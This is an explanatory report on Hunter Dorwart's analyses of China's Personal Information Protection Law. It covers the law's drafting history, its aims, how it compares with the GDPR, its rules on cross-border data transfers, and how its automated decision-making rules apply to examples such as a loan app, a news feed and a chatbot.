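# Hunter Dorwart's analysis of China's Personal Information Protection Law

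## Who is Hunter Dorwart, and what has he written about China's data protection law?

Hunter Dorwart is a lawyer who wrote or co-wrote four texts on Chinese data protection between July 2021 and 2022. Their main subject is the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), China's first comprehensive law on the use of personal information. China's legislature adopted it on 20 August 2021, and it has been in force since 1 November that year. Dorwart was then working for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank that studies data privacy. He wrote chiefly for readers outside China who knew European or American privacy rules and now had to deal with Chinese ones.

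### Career

Dorwart worked in communications policy before he moved into data protection. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) page *Hunter Dorwart* lists work on global digital development at the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, and a period at the Telecommunications Industry Association, which sets technical standards. Before that, he was at a small law firm and at the International Bar Association, where he helped coordinate a project on the legal implications of artificial intelligence. At FPF he was Policy Counsel on the Global Privacy team, where he analysed new bills, laws and regulatory actions on personal data around the world, including in China. He also wrote about Indonesia's data protection bill and open banking, in which customers let outside firms access their bank records.

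Dorwart's contributor profile at DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, lists him as a Policy Fellow at FPF. By August 2023 he had moved to the law firm Bird & Bird. Webster and Zhou's *Forum*, a collection of comments DigiChina gathered that month on a draft AI law written by Chinese scholars, lists him as an associate there. The Legal 500's *Hunter Dorwart*, an entry in a directory of lawyers, places him in the firm's privacy and data protection group in London. In the entry, he describes his practice as mostly compliance work (privacy policies, commercial contracts, GDPR audits, transfers of data between countries) and mentions having lived and worked in the United States, Europe and China. Bird & Bird supplied the entry, which is undated, so it does not show whether he still works there in late 2026.

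### The PIPL and the laws around it

A data protection law governs how companies and public offices handle information about people, including when they may collect it, what they must tell the person and how long they may keep it. It also gives people rights against these organisations, such as the right to see and correct their records, and gives an authority the power to investigate and fine. Privacy in the older sense is narrower, since it protects what people want to keep to themselves. A shop's list of customers and their addresses may hold no secrets, but a data protection law still covers it. European law treats privacy and data protection as separate matters. The PIPL does too, as Dorwart, Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna and Clarisse Girot observed in *China's New Comprehensive Data Protection Law*, their August 2021 article for the Future of Privacy Forum ("the 2021 analysis").

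People usually compare major privacy laws with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The GDPR applies across sectors, whereas the United States has separate rules for particular industries and groups of consumers. It also covers organisations outside Europe that handle Europeans' data. Lee (2021), in *Personal Data, Global Effects*, gave this reach as one reason for the comparison. Lee described the draft PIPL as a third way between the American and European models, with more weight on national security than either.

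China's main data protection regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), created in 2014. The PIPL did not create an independent, European-style data protection authority, and Lee noted that the CAC would both enforce the rules and make policy. Mingli Shi, another contributor to the 2023 *Forum*, listed the Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the market regulator among the bodies that still shared supervision. Shi compared this arrangement to the Chinese image of nine dragons governing the water.

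The GDPR calls whoever decides why and how to use personal data a "controller", and a firm that only works on the controller's behalf a "processor". Earlier Chinese practice had a word for "controller", but the drafters of the PIPL replaced it with *chulizhe*, which Chinese writers had sometimes used for "processor". Lee explains that DigiChina's translators translated *chulizhe* as "handler" to avoid confusion, and the 2021 analysis uses the same word.

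The PIPL came late in a series of laws. *Before and after China's new Data Laws (2023)*, a study of tracking in mobile apps, traces the beginning of Chinese data law to a 2012 decision by the National People's Congress on protecting online information. The Cybersecurity Law followed in June 2017. It mainly covers network security but includes some rules on personal information, and it requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep certain data inside the country. In May 2018, the month the GDPR took effect, China issued a Personal Information Security Specification. This technical standard was not binding, but according to Lee it became the main reference for regulators.

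The congress then approved the Civil Code in May 2020. The Code lists the protection of personal data among individuals' "personality rights" and sets basic rules in Articles 1034 to 1039. It matters for Dorwart's work on the courts because people can rely on it in ordinary civil suits. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers data generally, whether or not they concern a person, and sorts them into classes with corresponding security duties. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Evolving Data Governance Regime* (2022) lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the PIPL alongside more than half a dozen narrower measures, on subjects from scientific data to cars.

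These laws overlap. A company that wants to send customer records abroad has to check the PIPL because the records concern people, and the Data Security Law because the state may class some of them as "important data". Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* refers to "Three Fundamental Laws" and treats the Civil Code's privacy provisions as basically consistent with them. Conventus Law reported that the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 2026, to raise penalties and align it more closely with the PIPL and the Data Security Law.

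### From first draft to adoption

China had tried to write such a law in the early 2000s, when a government office asked a team of scholars to work on one. The team produced a draft in 2005, but the effort then stalled for years. When lawmakers returned to the subject in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that little of the old text was kept in the new one, according to the introduction to the *Forum*. Li and Chen (2023), in *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists*, describe the delay as more deliberate. They say China first experimented in neighbouring fields such as consumer protection, cybersecurity and criminal law, and held off from a single comprehensive statute until it could use the GDPR as a template for its own purposes.

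The National People's Congress released the first official draft in October 2020. Lee, writing in January 2021, expected revisions "at least in small ways" and thought the law might take months or years to come into effect. It passed about ten months after the first draft was released. The law firm Baker McKenzie recorded two drafts and a public comment period before the vote. The congress's Standing Committee, which legislates between the yearly full sessions, passed the law, though the 2021 analysis credits the congress itself, a common shorthand.

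Some of the revisions were more than small. The 2021 analysis traces several of them:

- The second draft reversed the burden of proof in claims for damages, so that a handler is liable unless it can show that it was not at fault.
- A right to have one's data moved to another handler, which the GDPR calls portability, came in only with the third version.
- Earlier drafts required parental consent for children's data only where the handler knew, or should have known, the child's age. The adopted law drops that condition and requires consent for every child under 14.
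- The final version lets employers use some staff data without consent where personnel management under labour rules or a collective contract makes it necessary.

The first three changes made the law harder on companies, and the last made it easier on them. China Briefing's *China's Personal Information Protection Law* shows the two drafts and the final text side by side, so readers can compare the wording of each article.

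All this happened while the government was cracking down on the technology industry. Dorwart's *Chinese Data Protection in Transition* describes a series of competition cases that touched nearly every part of the digital economy, and growing public anger over the misuse of personal data. One example is a high school student in Shandong province who died of a heart attack after phone scammers tricked her using details from a badly run school database. Another is a 2018 lawsuit in which a consumer organisation accused the search company Baidu of collecting users' information without consent.

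Regulatory pressure grew in the summer of 2021. On 2 July the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of Didi Chuxing, China's leading ride-hailing company. That month the central authorities also published a policy paper that addressed data security and called for closer supervision of Chinese firms listing abroad. Less than two weeks after the PIPL's adoption, Fortune (2021) reported on draft rules for recommendation algorithms and quoted a comment that regulators had taken "an aggressive stance" towards the industry.

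### The four texts

The Didi review prompted Dorwart's first text on the subject. He and Zanfir-Fortuna, a colleague at the Future of Privacy Forum, wrote the organization's *Spotlight on the Emerging Chinese Data Protection Framework* in July 2021, when the PIPL was still a draft. The CAC had announced the review two days after Didi raised about $4 billion on the New York stock market. Dorwart and Zanfir-Fortuna used the case to show foreign readers how the future privacy regulator was likely to enforce the law. The case was a reasonable choice, though the review concerned cybersecurity and the CAC opened it under older rules.

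The 2021 analysis came out the following month, as the legislature adopted the law. It explains the statute under nine headings, from the data that the law covers to the penalties for breaking it, giving Chinese terms next to the English and comparing the law with the GDPR throughout. It best suits lawyers and privacy officers who know European law well and want to find out quickly what is different. Dorwart wrote it with Zanfir-Fortuna and Girot, and the text does not mark who wrote which part, so the judgements in it cannot be attributed to Dorwart alone. The three called their work "preliminary analysis". The law would not take effect for more than two months, and no regulator or court had yet applied it. Their comments on enforcement are therefore interpretations of the statute's text, informed by how Chinese agencies had acted under earlier laws.

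Dorwart is the sole author of the localisation guide, *Demystifying Data Localization in China*, which FPF published on 21 February 2022. The guide helps organisations decide whether they must store data inside the country (data localisation) and, if not, how they may lawfully send it abroad. It takes them through ten steps and ends with a flowchart. FPF notes in its announcement, *New FPF Report*, that the guide is not legal advice. Dorwart described the framework as "still in flux and incomplete", and the CAC's detailed measures on security assessments for transfers indeed took effect only in September 2022, according to a table compiled by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

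The last text, *Chinese Data Protection in Transition* (the courts paper), is also by Dorwart alone and is the most academic of the four. The Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference accepted it for its 2022 meeting. Dorwart argues that scholars had watched China's central agencies closely but paid little attention to the courts, so he asks whether individuals can enforce their new rights by suing. He examines the relevant provisions of the PIPL and the Civil Code, recent privacy cases, and the place of courts in the Chinese system of government, drawing on both Chinese- and English-language scholarship. He acknowledges that the paper is not an exhaustive survey of the litigation and that it leaves out some well-known problems of Chinese justice, including the execution of judgments and the subordination of courts to other institutions.

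### Who has used them

The few known uses of these texts are descriptive. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) lists the localisation guide for its members on a web page titled *Demystifying Data Localization in China*. The entry describes the guide's contents in two sentences and credits FPF without naming Dorwart.

One scholarly article cites him. In *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization*, Swire and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) argue that localisation rules weaken an organisation's defences against cyberattack because its security staff can no longer see all of its data from one place. They mention that China has required localisation for critical infrastructure since 2017, and a footnote cites an article by Jinhe Liu and FPF's announcement of the guide. Their argument doesn't depend on this background citation, and most of their evidence concerns the European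 Union and India.

Two other works that one might expect to cite Dorwart do not. A 2022 paper by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, covers the PIPL and the Data Security Law and cites DigiChina translations and law firm notes. Li and Chen examine the GDPR's influence on the PIPL, a question that recurs in the 2021 analysis. Their reference list includes several short comparisons of the two laws by practitioners, but not the 2021 analysis.

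The small number of citations is a poor measure of how many people read the texts, because Dorwart wrote the localisation guide for compliance staff, who seldom publish work that cites sources. The courts paper is also harder to cite because the copy on FPF's website is marked as a draft, not for distribution or citation.

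## What does the analysis say the law is for, and how does it differ from the GDPR?

Dorwart, Zanfir-Fortuna and Girot read the PIPL as a data protection law modeled on the GDPR that also serves the Chinese state's interests in security, sovereignty and influence abroad. Most of this reading fits the adopted law, although some details come from earlier drafts.

### The aims

In the Future of Privacy Forum's 2021 analysis, the three authors list four official aims, citing Article 1:

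- to protect the rights and interests of individuals
- to regulate the handling of personal information
- to safeguard the lawful and orderly flow of data
- to facilitate the reasonable use of personal information

The adopted Article 1 lists only three aims. None concerns the flow of data in the legislature's English version, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). The first draft included such an aim, which Creemers, Shi and Dudley's *Translation* (2020) renders as safeguarding the "lawful, orderly, and free flow" of personal information. DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) shows that the aim was already absent from the second draft.

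Article 1 of the GDPR pairs the protection of people with the free movement of personal data within the EU. The first draft of China's law had a similar pairing, but lawmakers removed it.

The law kept the economic aim of promoting reasonable use of personal data. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021), the official Chinese text, includes the drafters' reports to lawmakers. In the first report, from October 2020, the legislative official Liu Junchen gave three reasons for the law: stronger legal protection, order in cyberspace and the healthy growth of the digital economy. Liu called personal data the core and foundation of big data.

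The 2021 analysis finds further aims in other articles. One is national security, which it links mainly to the rules on storing data in China and sending it abroad. This reading is reasonable, since Article 40 requires operators of critical infrastructure and handlers of large volumes of data to keep personal information in the country. But Liu also told lawmakers that the draft left the general measures on network and data security to the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, so the PIPL is only a small part of China's data security system.

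Another aim is digital sovereignty, meaning state control over the country's data and networks. Under Article 42, the CAC may publicly list foreign organisations that violate Chinese citizens' data rights or harm national security, and may restrict or ban transfers to them. Article 43 lets China respond in kind to countries that discriminate against it in data protection. The 2021 analysis calls these responses "retaliatory". Two days after the law's adoption, Creemers and Webster (2021) changed that word in *Translation* to "reciprocal", which is closer to the Chinese.

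According to the analysis, the law also reflects an ambition to shape global rules. Article 12 commits the state to helping write international rules on personal information and to promoting mutual recognition of standards. The analysis connects this to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign infrastructure projects, and to regional and world trade talks. Article 12 mentions none of these, but in August 2021 lawmakers added a clause that allows transfers under treaties. The committee's report refers to treaties on economic and trade cooperation.

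### Point by point against the GDPR

The two laws share much of their structure, and both cover public bodies as well as companies. The table shows the main similarities and differences, with article numbers from the adopted PIPL.

| Point | GDPR | PIPL |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | Any information relating to an identified or identifiable person (Art. 4) | Nearly the same; expressly leaves out anonymised information (Art. 4) |
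| Sensitive data | Closed list, including health, religion, ethnic origin and political opinions (Art. 9) | Open list: anything whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property (Art. 28) |
| Legal grounds | Six, including legitimate interests (Art. 6) | Seven, without legitimate interests (Art. 13) |
| Special forms of consent | Explicit consent for some uses, such as sensitive data | Separate consent for several uses, including sensitive data and transfers abroad (Arts. 23, 25, 26, 29, 39) |
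| Reach abroad | Firms that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour (Art. 3) | Much the same two cases, plus any others that laws or regulations add (Art. 3) |
| Portability | Right to receive one's data and to have them sent to another firm where feasible (Art. 20) | Right to have data moved to another handler, on conditions that the CAC sets (Art. 45) |
| Large platforms | No special duties | Outside supervision, platform rules, action against offenders and public reports (Art. 58) |

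The PIPL's open definition of sensitive data covers more everyday business activity than the GDPR's special categories do. Its examples include bank account details, location tracking, and all personal information about children under 14. A food delivery app that tracks its couriers therefore handles sensitive data in China, whereas location alone is not a special category under the GDPR. The 2021 analysis notes that the PIPL has no specific rule on criminal records. The open definition could still cover them, because leaking a conviction can easily harm someone's dignity.

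In 2021, the PIPL left the conditions for data portability to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and did not say how many users make a platform large. The State Council, China's cabinet, settled much of this in its Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025. These limit portability to data that a person agreed to provide or that a firm collected under a contract, which is close to the European rule. They define large platforms as those with at least 50 million registered users or 10 million monthly active users that also have complex businesses and a significant effect on the country's security or economy. *大型网络平台个人信息保护规定(征求意见稿)* (2025), the CAC's draft rules on how large platforms protect personal information, may add more detail.

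### The missing ground

A handler may use personal information only on one of the grounds in Article 13:

1. the person's consent
2. a contract with the person, or certain kinds of staff management
3. a legal duty
4. a public health emergency, or another emergency that threatens life, health or property
5. news reporting and similar activities in the public interest
6. reasonable use of information that is already lawfully public
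7. other circumstances in laws or administrative regulations

Suppose an online shop wants to check each order against patterns from past card fraud, using the customer's device, location and payment history. In Europe it can rely on legitimate interests, and the GDPR's preamble gives fraud prevention as an example. The shop must weigh its need against its customers' interests, and customers may object, but it doesn't have to ask them first.

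In China the shop must find another legal ground. Consent works badly because a fraudster can refuse or withdraw it. The shop could argue that it needs the check to carry out the sale, but this is more convincing for checking the card in use than for training a model on years of old orders. A bank may have a legal duty to look for fraud, but an ordinary shop usually doesn't. The emergency ground covers threats to property but hardly fits routine screening. So the PIPL doesn't prohibit the shop's plan, but the shop can be less sure that the plan is lawful than it could be under the GDPR.

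According to the 2021 analysis, companies had long asked for a legitimate interests ground, and later regulations might add one. It treats the new exception for staff data as a sign that lawmakers were moving that way. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's reports suggest otherwise. The draft of 17 August 2021 had a broad exception for staff management, which the committee narrowed two days later because some members wanted limits. The State Council's 2025 regulations did not add a legitimate interests ground.

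Dorwart's texts differ on how much the law depends on consent. In the 2021 analysis, he and his co-authors say that the seven grounds rank equally and welcome this as a move away from earlier Chinese laws centred on consent. In the courts paper, he says that the law relies heavily on consent. The adopted text supports the 2021 analysis on legal rank, since under Article 13 a handler with any of the other six grounds does not need consent. But Liu described "notice and consent" as the core of the handling rules, with the other grounds meant to deal with the complexity of economic and social life. Those grounds are fairly narrow, so a business that would use legitimate interests in Europe will often have to ask for consent in China. Dorwart's two statements are compatible if the first is about legal rank and the second about practice.

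The law is less clear on whether a handler needs separate consent when it already has another legal ground. Article 13 suggests not, but Article 39 requires separate consent for transfers abroad without mentioning an exception. The 2021 analysis treats separate consent as necessary for every such transfer, but the CAC's 2023 standard contract requires it only where the transfer itself is based on consent.

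### Sending data abroad

Under Article 38, a handler that needs to send personal information out of China must normally use one of these routes:

- pass a security assessment by the CAC
- obtain certification from a specialised body
- sign a contract with the foreign recipient on the CAC's standard terms
- meet another condition set by law or by the CAC

Some handlers, such as operators of critical infrastructure, must pass the assessment. Whichever route applies, the handler must tell people who will receive their data and why, and take steps to ensure that the recipient protects the data to the PIPL's standard.

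Certification and standard contracts also exist under the GDPR, but the PIPL lacks the simplest European route, the adequacy decision, in which the European Commission declares that a country protects data well enough to receive it freely. The 2021 analysis attributes the omission to influential Chinese academics. They had argued that the EU's list of adequate countries and a US-backed certification scheme among Pacific economies divide the world into exclusive blocs. The analysis infers that China preferred to negotiate mutual recognition with its partners. This inference is plausible and fits Article 12, but the analysis names none of the academics, and the drafters' reports do not discuss the question.

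Dorwart's later localisation guide differs from the 2021 analysis in saying that the PIPL and the Data Security Law both propose a "whitelist" that would work much like adequacy. The only list of foreign recipients the PIPL provides for is the blacklist in Article 42, so the 2021 analysis is more reliable on this point.

The localisation guide is more useful as a procedure. It has ten steps:

1. Check whether Chinese law applies and whether a "transfer" is taking place. Letting someone abroad view data stored in China probably counts.
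2. Find out whether the organisation operates critical infrastructure or belongs to another special category, such as car data processors.
3. Identify the data, in particular any "important data", whose leak or misuse could harm national security or the public interest.
4. Work out whether the CAC must assess the transfer.
5. Check for a separate cybersecurity review, as in the Didi case. Dorwart expected this to be rare.
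6. Look for an exception, such as a contract with the person concerned.
7. Otherwise, choose a route under Article 38.
8. Check whether a treaty applies. None did in February 2022.
9. Settle the duties of any outside firm that processes the data on the handler's behalf.
10. If a foreign court or police force has demanded the data, get approval from the Chinese authorities first.

The order is sensible because an organisation learns early whether it must keep its data in China. Steps 4, 6 and 7 are the most out of date. Dorwart had to take his thresholds from a late 2021 draft, which required an assessment for handlers with data on at least 1 million people. It also required one for handlers that had sent the data of more than 100,000 people, or the sensitive data of more than 10,000, abroad.

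The CAC kept these numbers in the measures that took effect in September 2022, and its rules on standard contracts followed in June 2023. In March 2024, it relaxed the whole system with its Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows, which set the thresholds below. Handlers count the people whose data they have sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

| What the handler sends abroad | What it must do |
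|---|---|
| Non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three procedures |
| Non-sensitive data on 100,000 to under 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certification |
| Non-sensitive data on 1 million people or more, or sensitive data on 10,000 or more | CAC security assessment |
| Important data, in any amount | CAC security assessment |

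Operators of critical infrastructure still need an assessment regardless of volume, unless an exemption applies. The 2024 provisions exempt transfers that are necessary for a contract with the person (a flight booking, for example), for managing staff across borders under labour rules or collective contracts, or in an emergency. Free trade zones may also list the data that need a procedure and exempt the rest. Exempt transfers do not count towards the thresholds, but the duties to inform people and assess risks still apply.

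In 2022, a hotel chain sending the contact details of 300,000 loyalty members to its head office abroad would have needed a CAC assessment. Now it can use a standard contract. If it also forwards guests' bookings to hotels overseas, the contract exemption covers the data needed for those bookings. Certification, the last of the three routes to become fully usable, has had its own measures since January 2026.

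### Traces of earlier drafts

In several places, including the aim since dropped from Article 1, the 2021 analysis describes a draft rather than the adopted law. Some of these errors are only in the article numbers. The analysis cites Article 21 for joint handling, which is in Article 20 of the adopted law. It cites both Articles 21 and 22 for entrusted handling, where an outside firm works on the handler's behalf, but the correct number is 21. For cameras in public places, it cites Article 27 in one passage and, correctly, Article 26 in another. It cites Article 52 for the duty of foreign handlers to appoint a representative in China, which is in Article 53. All the wrong numbers match the first draft in the translation by Creemers and colleagues.

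Other slips change what the law requires:

- The authors say that public bodies must generally notify people and obtain their consent. The adopted Article 35 requires only notice.
- They define sensitive information by the risk of discrimination or grave harm, and include race and ethnicity among the examples. The final Article 28 refers to dignity instead of discrimination, drops the word "grave" and no longer lists race or ethnicity.
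- They report a ban on re-identifying anonymised data. It was in the first draft, but not in the second or the adopted law.
- They describe the duties of large platforms as new just before adoption. DigiChina's translation shows three of them in the April draft.

The likely reason is that the 2021 analysis updates a text based on drafts of the law. The later localisation guide gives the correct articles for entrusted handling and treaties. Anyone who needs the exact rule should check the 2021 analysis against the adopted text. The translation by Creemers and Webster is convenient for this.

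### Two other explanations of the law

The 2021 analysis says that the GDPR "served as a reference" for the drafters and that China often borrows from continental European law. A common theory makes the stronger claim that governments copy EU data law because they want data to flow freely from Europe, because their big companies already comply with it, or because they consider it the best standard. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules to the rest of the world the "Brussels Effect".

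Li and Chen argue that none of these motives explains China's choice. Neither side has seriously discussed an adequacy decision for China, and state surveillance makes one unrealistic. Google and Facebook, which might have lobbied for European-style rules, have left the Chinese market. A government that insists on sovereignty in cyberspace is also unlikely to see the EU as a model.

Li and Chen instead compare China to a spacecraft that uses a planet's gravity to pick up speed and change course. Chinese lawmakers used the GDPR's prestige and ready-made rules to pass a law quickly, and Li and Chen expect them to steer it towards cyber sovereignty later. The drafters' first report partly supports this view. In it, the drafters say they drew on foreign experience, but they mention the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum alongside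 the EU, and stress China's own conditions.

This challenges the 2021 analysis less than it challenges Bradford, because Dorwart and his co-authors never claim that China simply followed Europe. They treat sovereignty as one of several aims, whereas Li and Chen expect it to dominate in the long run. The 2024 export rules complicate that forecast because they made it easier for data to leave China. Li and Chen acknowledge that the rules are looser but doubt that this brings adequacy any closer.

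Mark Jia, an American law professor, argues in *Authoritarian Privacy* (2024) that the law also served the party-state's need for legitimacy. He accepts that China wanted to develop its digital economy, protect national security and gain influence abroad, much the same aims that the 2021 analysis lists. But ordinary people were also suffering from data theft, fraud and intrusive apps, and in his view a privacy law let the leadership present itself as their protector against companies, criminals and even local officials. It might also soften criticism of the central government's own surveillance.

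Liu's speech to lawmakers fits this account well. Liu described data protection as among the issues people cared about most, counted 39 bills and suggestions from congress delegates and 32 proposals from members of the national advisory body, and credited Xi Jinping with repeatedly calling for the protection of personal information. The speech is weak evidence of private motives, but it shows that the leadership wanted credit for responding to public anger. Li and Chen object that theories like Jia's do not fully explain why China chose a law so similar to the GDPR. Jia's argument better explains why China wanted a privacy law at all, which the 2021 analysis barely considers.

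## What does it say about automated decisions, and how far do those rules reach AI?

The PIPL regulates computer programs that assess people and make decisions about them. Its rules cover a lender's credit scoring and a personalised news feed, but usually not a chatbot that only answers questions. The 2021 analysis's four-bullet summary of these rules is mostly accurate, but it leaves out news feeds and takes one important condition from an early draft.

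### The definition

Article 73(2) of the Personal Information Protection Law defines automated decision-making as using a program to analyse or assess someone's behaviour, habits, interests, finances, health, credit or other status, and to make a decision. Analysis alone doesn't qualify, so the definition doesn't cover a shop that totals its customers' spending for an annual report without making a decision about any of them.

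The law's definition of automated decision-making doesn't depend on the kind of software. It covers a ten-line credit rule with an automatic cut-off, but not a large AI model that translates a menu.

The 2021 analysis uses the first draft's definition of automated decision-making, as translated by Creemers, Shi and Dudley (2020) in *Personal Information Protection Law (Draft)*. That translation joins the verbs so that the program seems to "decide" a person's habits and hobbies. DigiChina revised the translation two days after the law was adopted to make clear that the decision follows from the assessment.

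Article 73(2) defines automated decision-making for the whole law. Xixin Wang (2026), a professor of administrative law at Peking University, writes in *China*, a survey of automated decisions by public authorities, that Article 24 leaves the term undefined, but this is true only of Article 24 read alone. Wang adds, more convincingly, that no national law defines automated *administrative* decisions. The general definition fits some of these awkwardly. For example, a camera system that fines a car's owner for speeding makes a decision, but it is debatable whether it assesses the owner's behaviour or only records one event.

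### Article 24 and the authors' summary

The first paragraph of Article 24 applies to every automated decision that uses personal information, however minor. The handler must make the decision-making transparent and the result fair and just. It may not give people unreasonably different prices or other terms of trade.

Lawmakers added the price rule in the third draft. The National People's Congress Constitution and Law Committee attributed it to demands for action against *dashuju shashu*, roughly "using big data to fleece regular customers", in its report of 17 August 2021 to the Standing Committee. In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), technology policy analyst Paul Triolo described how platforms charged more to people who had bought the same thing before, who owned expensive phones or whose purchases suggested a large budget. The law bans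 only "unreasonable" differences and does not define which differences are unreasonable.

The second paragraph covers marketing and "information push", meaning content that a service selects and sends to a person. The handler must offer either an option that does not target personal traits or a convenient way to refuse. The first draft required the non-targeted option. DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China (Draft)* (2021) shows that the April 2021 draft let handlers provide a way to refuse instead. Lawmakers presented this as an improvement, but it also lets a company comply without offering a non-targeted option.

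Under the third paragraph, a person may demand an explanation of a decision that has a major influence on their rights and interests, and may refuse to have the handler make such a decision by automated means alone. Article 55 requires an impact assessment before a handler uses personal information for any automated decision-making, whether or not the effect is major.

The 2021 analysis mixes these rules with older wording:

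| Point | First draft | 2021 analysis | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for results | Fair and reasonable | Fair and reasonable | Fair and just |
| Unreasonable price differences | No rule | Banned | Banned |
| What the opt-out covers | Marketing and information push | Targeted marketing | Marketing and information push |
| Form of the opt-out | Non-personal option | Non-personal option or convenient refusal | Non-personal option or convenient refusal |
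| When a person may demand an explanation | When they believe the effect is major | When they believe the effect is major | When the decision has a major effect |

Dorwart and his co-authors evidently added the late changes on prices and refusal but kept the old condition for an explanation. Working from an old draft wouldn't explain why they left out "information push", because the phrase was in every version. It is also in Prighter's *Article 24*, a separate English translation. They probably dropped the phrase when shortening the sentence, though it is the part that matters most to social media and news apps.

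The word "believes" matters when the customer and the company disagree. Suppose a customer thinks a slightly higher delivery fee has a major effect on her. Under the first draft, her belief would have been enough to oblige the company to explain. Under the adopted law, the company can reply that the effect is minor, and she would have to persuade a regulator or a court otherwise. Under Article 48, she could still ask the company to explain its general data-handling rules, whether or not the effect is major.

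Dorwart repeats "believes" in the courts paper, in a list of rights that merges Article 48 with Article 24 and drops the word "major". But he is more cautious in a note under his table comparing the PIPL with the GDPR, where he mentions "some debate" about what the Chinese provisions on automated decisions mean in practice, especially in relation to the European ones. The note does not set out the competing views. The text leaves at least two questions open: whether a person can refuse before the automated decision or only afterwards, and what the handler must do next.

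### A loan app, step by step

An app that lends small sums might use a program to score applicants out of 100 from their bank records and repayment history. The program rejects anyone below 50, charges 18% a year for scores from 50 to 79, and charges 9% for scores of 80 or above. A shopkeeper who scores 62, borrows 20,000 yuan and repays it all after a year would pay 1,800 yuan more than she would at the 9% rate.

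1. **Definition.** The program assesses her finances and credit and then sets her rate, so Article 73(2) applies. It would apply equally if the program had rejected her.
2. **Impact assessment.** Before launching the system, the lender must examine whether its purpose and method are lawful, legitimate and necessary, how it affects applicants, and whether the safeguards match the risk. Automated decisions trigger this duty, and so does the use of sensitive data such as bank account details. The lender must keep the report for at least three years. The PIPL does not require it to publish the report, so the shopkeeper may never see it.
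3. **Legal ground and notice.** The lender can argue that it needs a credit check to conclude the contract. But it also needs a specific purpose and a sufficient need for using her account details, and must tell her why it needs them and how their use affects her. Article 29 calls for separate consent to the use of sensitive data, and a careful lender would get it.
4. **Price.** Charging her more because people with similar records default more often is probably reasonable. Charging her more than an equally risky borrower because she has an expensive phone, or has always accepted the first offer, probably isn't. The difference can be hard to find in a model that uses hundreds of inputs, and for this reason the lender should test for it during the impact assessment.
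5. **Marketing.** If the app later uses her spending to choose which loans to advertise to her, it must offer advertisements that ignore her traits or an easy way to stop them.
6. **Explanation.** She can demand one if the rate has a major influence on her rights and interests. A rejection for a loan that her shop depends on would be a strong case. An extra 1,800 yuan is less certain, because the law sets no amount.
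7. **Refusal.** If the influence is major, she can refuse to have the program alone decide. The natural consequence is that an employee looks at her application. The employee may still choose 18%, and nothing in Article 24 obliges the lender to offer her a loan.

If the lender rejects her request for an explanation or a human decision, it must give its reasons under Article 50, and she may sue.

The word "solely" is the weak point in Article 24, because a lender could have an employee approve each score with a click and then argue that a human had made the decision. The article does not specify how much the employee must know or be able to change. Given its purpose, it should be read to require someone who can actually reach a different result, but its wording does not settle the matter.

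### A news feed and a chatbot

A personalised news feed also falls under the definition. The program works out what a reader likes from what she opens and how long she stays, then decides what to show her next. The second paragraph of Article 24 treats information push as something companies do through automated decision-making, so even choosing which video to show counts as a decision.

The feed's operator must therefore carry out an impact assessment, meet the general duties of transparency and fairness, and offer either an option that isn't personalized or a way to refuse. The right to an explanation is much less likely to apply, since a single recommendation rarely has a major influence on anyone. A feed that shows everyone the newest stories in the same order falls outside Article 24 because it doesn't assess anyone.

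Letting users turn personalisation off may not change much in practice. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, another of DigiChina's experts, considered draft rules that would let users edit the labels a platform attaches to them. Toner said these labels play only a small part in how the video app Douyin chooses what to show. Viewing time and the exact videos watched matter at least as much, and are hard to show users in a readable form. Toner expected that the only real choice would be to turn personalisation off entirely, and doubted that many people would want to.

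The definition of automated decision-making usually does not cover a general chatbot. When a student asks for an explanation of inflation, the program produces text without assessing the student to make a decision about them. The rest of the PIPL still applies if the provider stores the conversation or trains a model on personal information, so the provider needs a legal ground and must give notice.

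The same chatbot can come under Article 24 in another role. If it stores a user's interests and uses them to choose advertisements, the opt-out rule applies. If a bank connects the chatbot to its loan system and lets it reject applicants, the bank has to meet all the duties in the loan example. Advice is harder to classify. If a user pastes in her bank statements and asks whether she can afford a flat, the chatbot assesses her finances but she makes the decision, so Article 24 probably doesn't apply, even if she follows the advice blindly.

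### The European rule

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person may ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

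Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, a handbook that compares countries, describes the Chinese right in almost the same words as the European one, but the two differ. The PIPL has no list of cases where automated decisions are permitted, so the shopkeeper keeps her right to refuse even if she needs the contract or agreed to the scoring. But she has to use that right, whereas the EU's Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a ban in principle, which protects even people who never object.

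The court gave that reading in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied her score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and the lender made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score properly, because the agency would not be making the decision and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

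The same gap could exist in China because Article 73(2) requires both an assessment and a decision. An outside firm that sold the loan app its scores could argue, as SCHUFA did, that it made no decision. A Chinese court could follow the European reasoning, but the PIPL's wording does not require it to.

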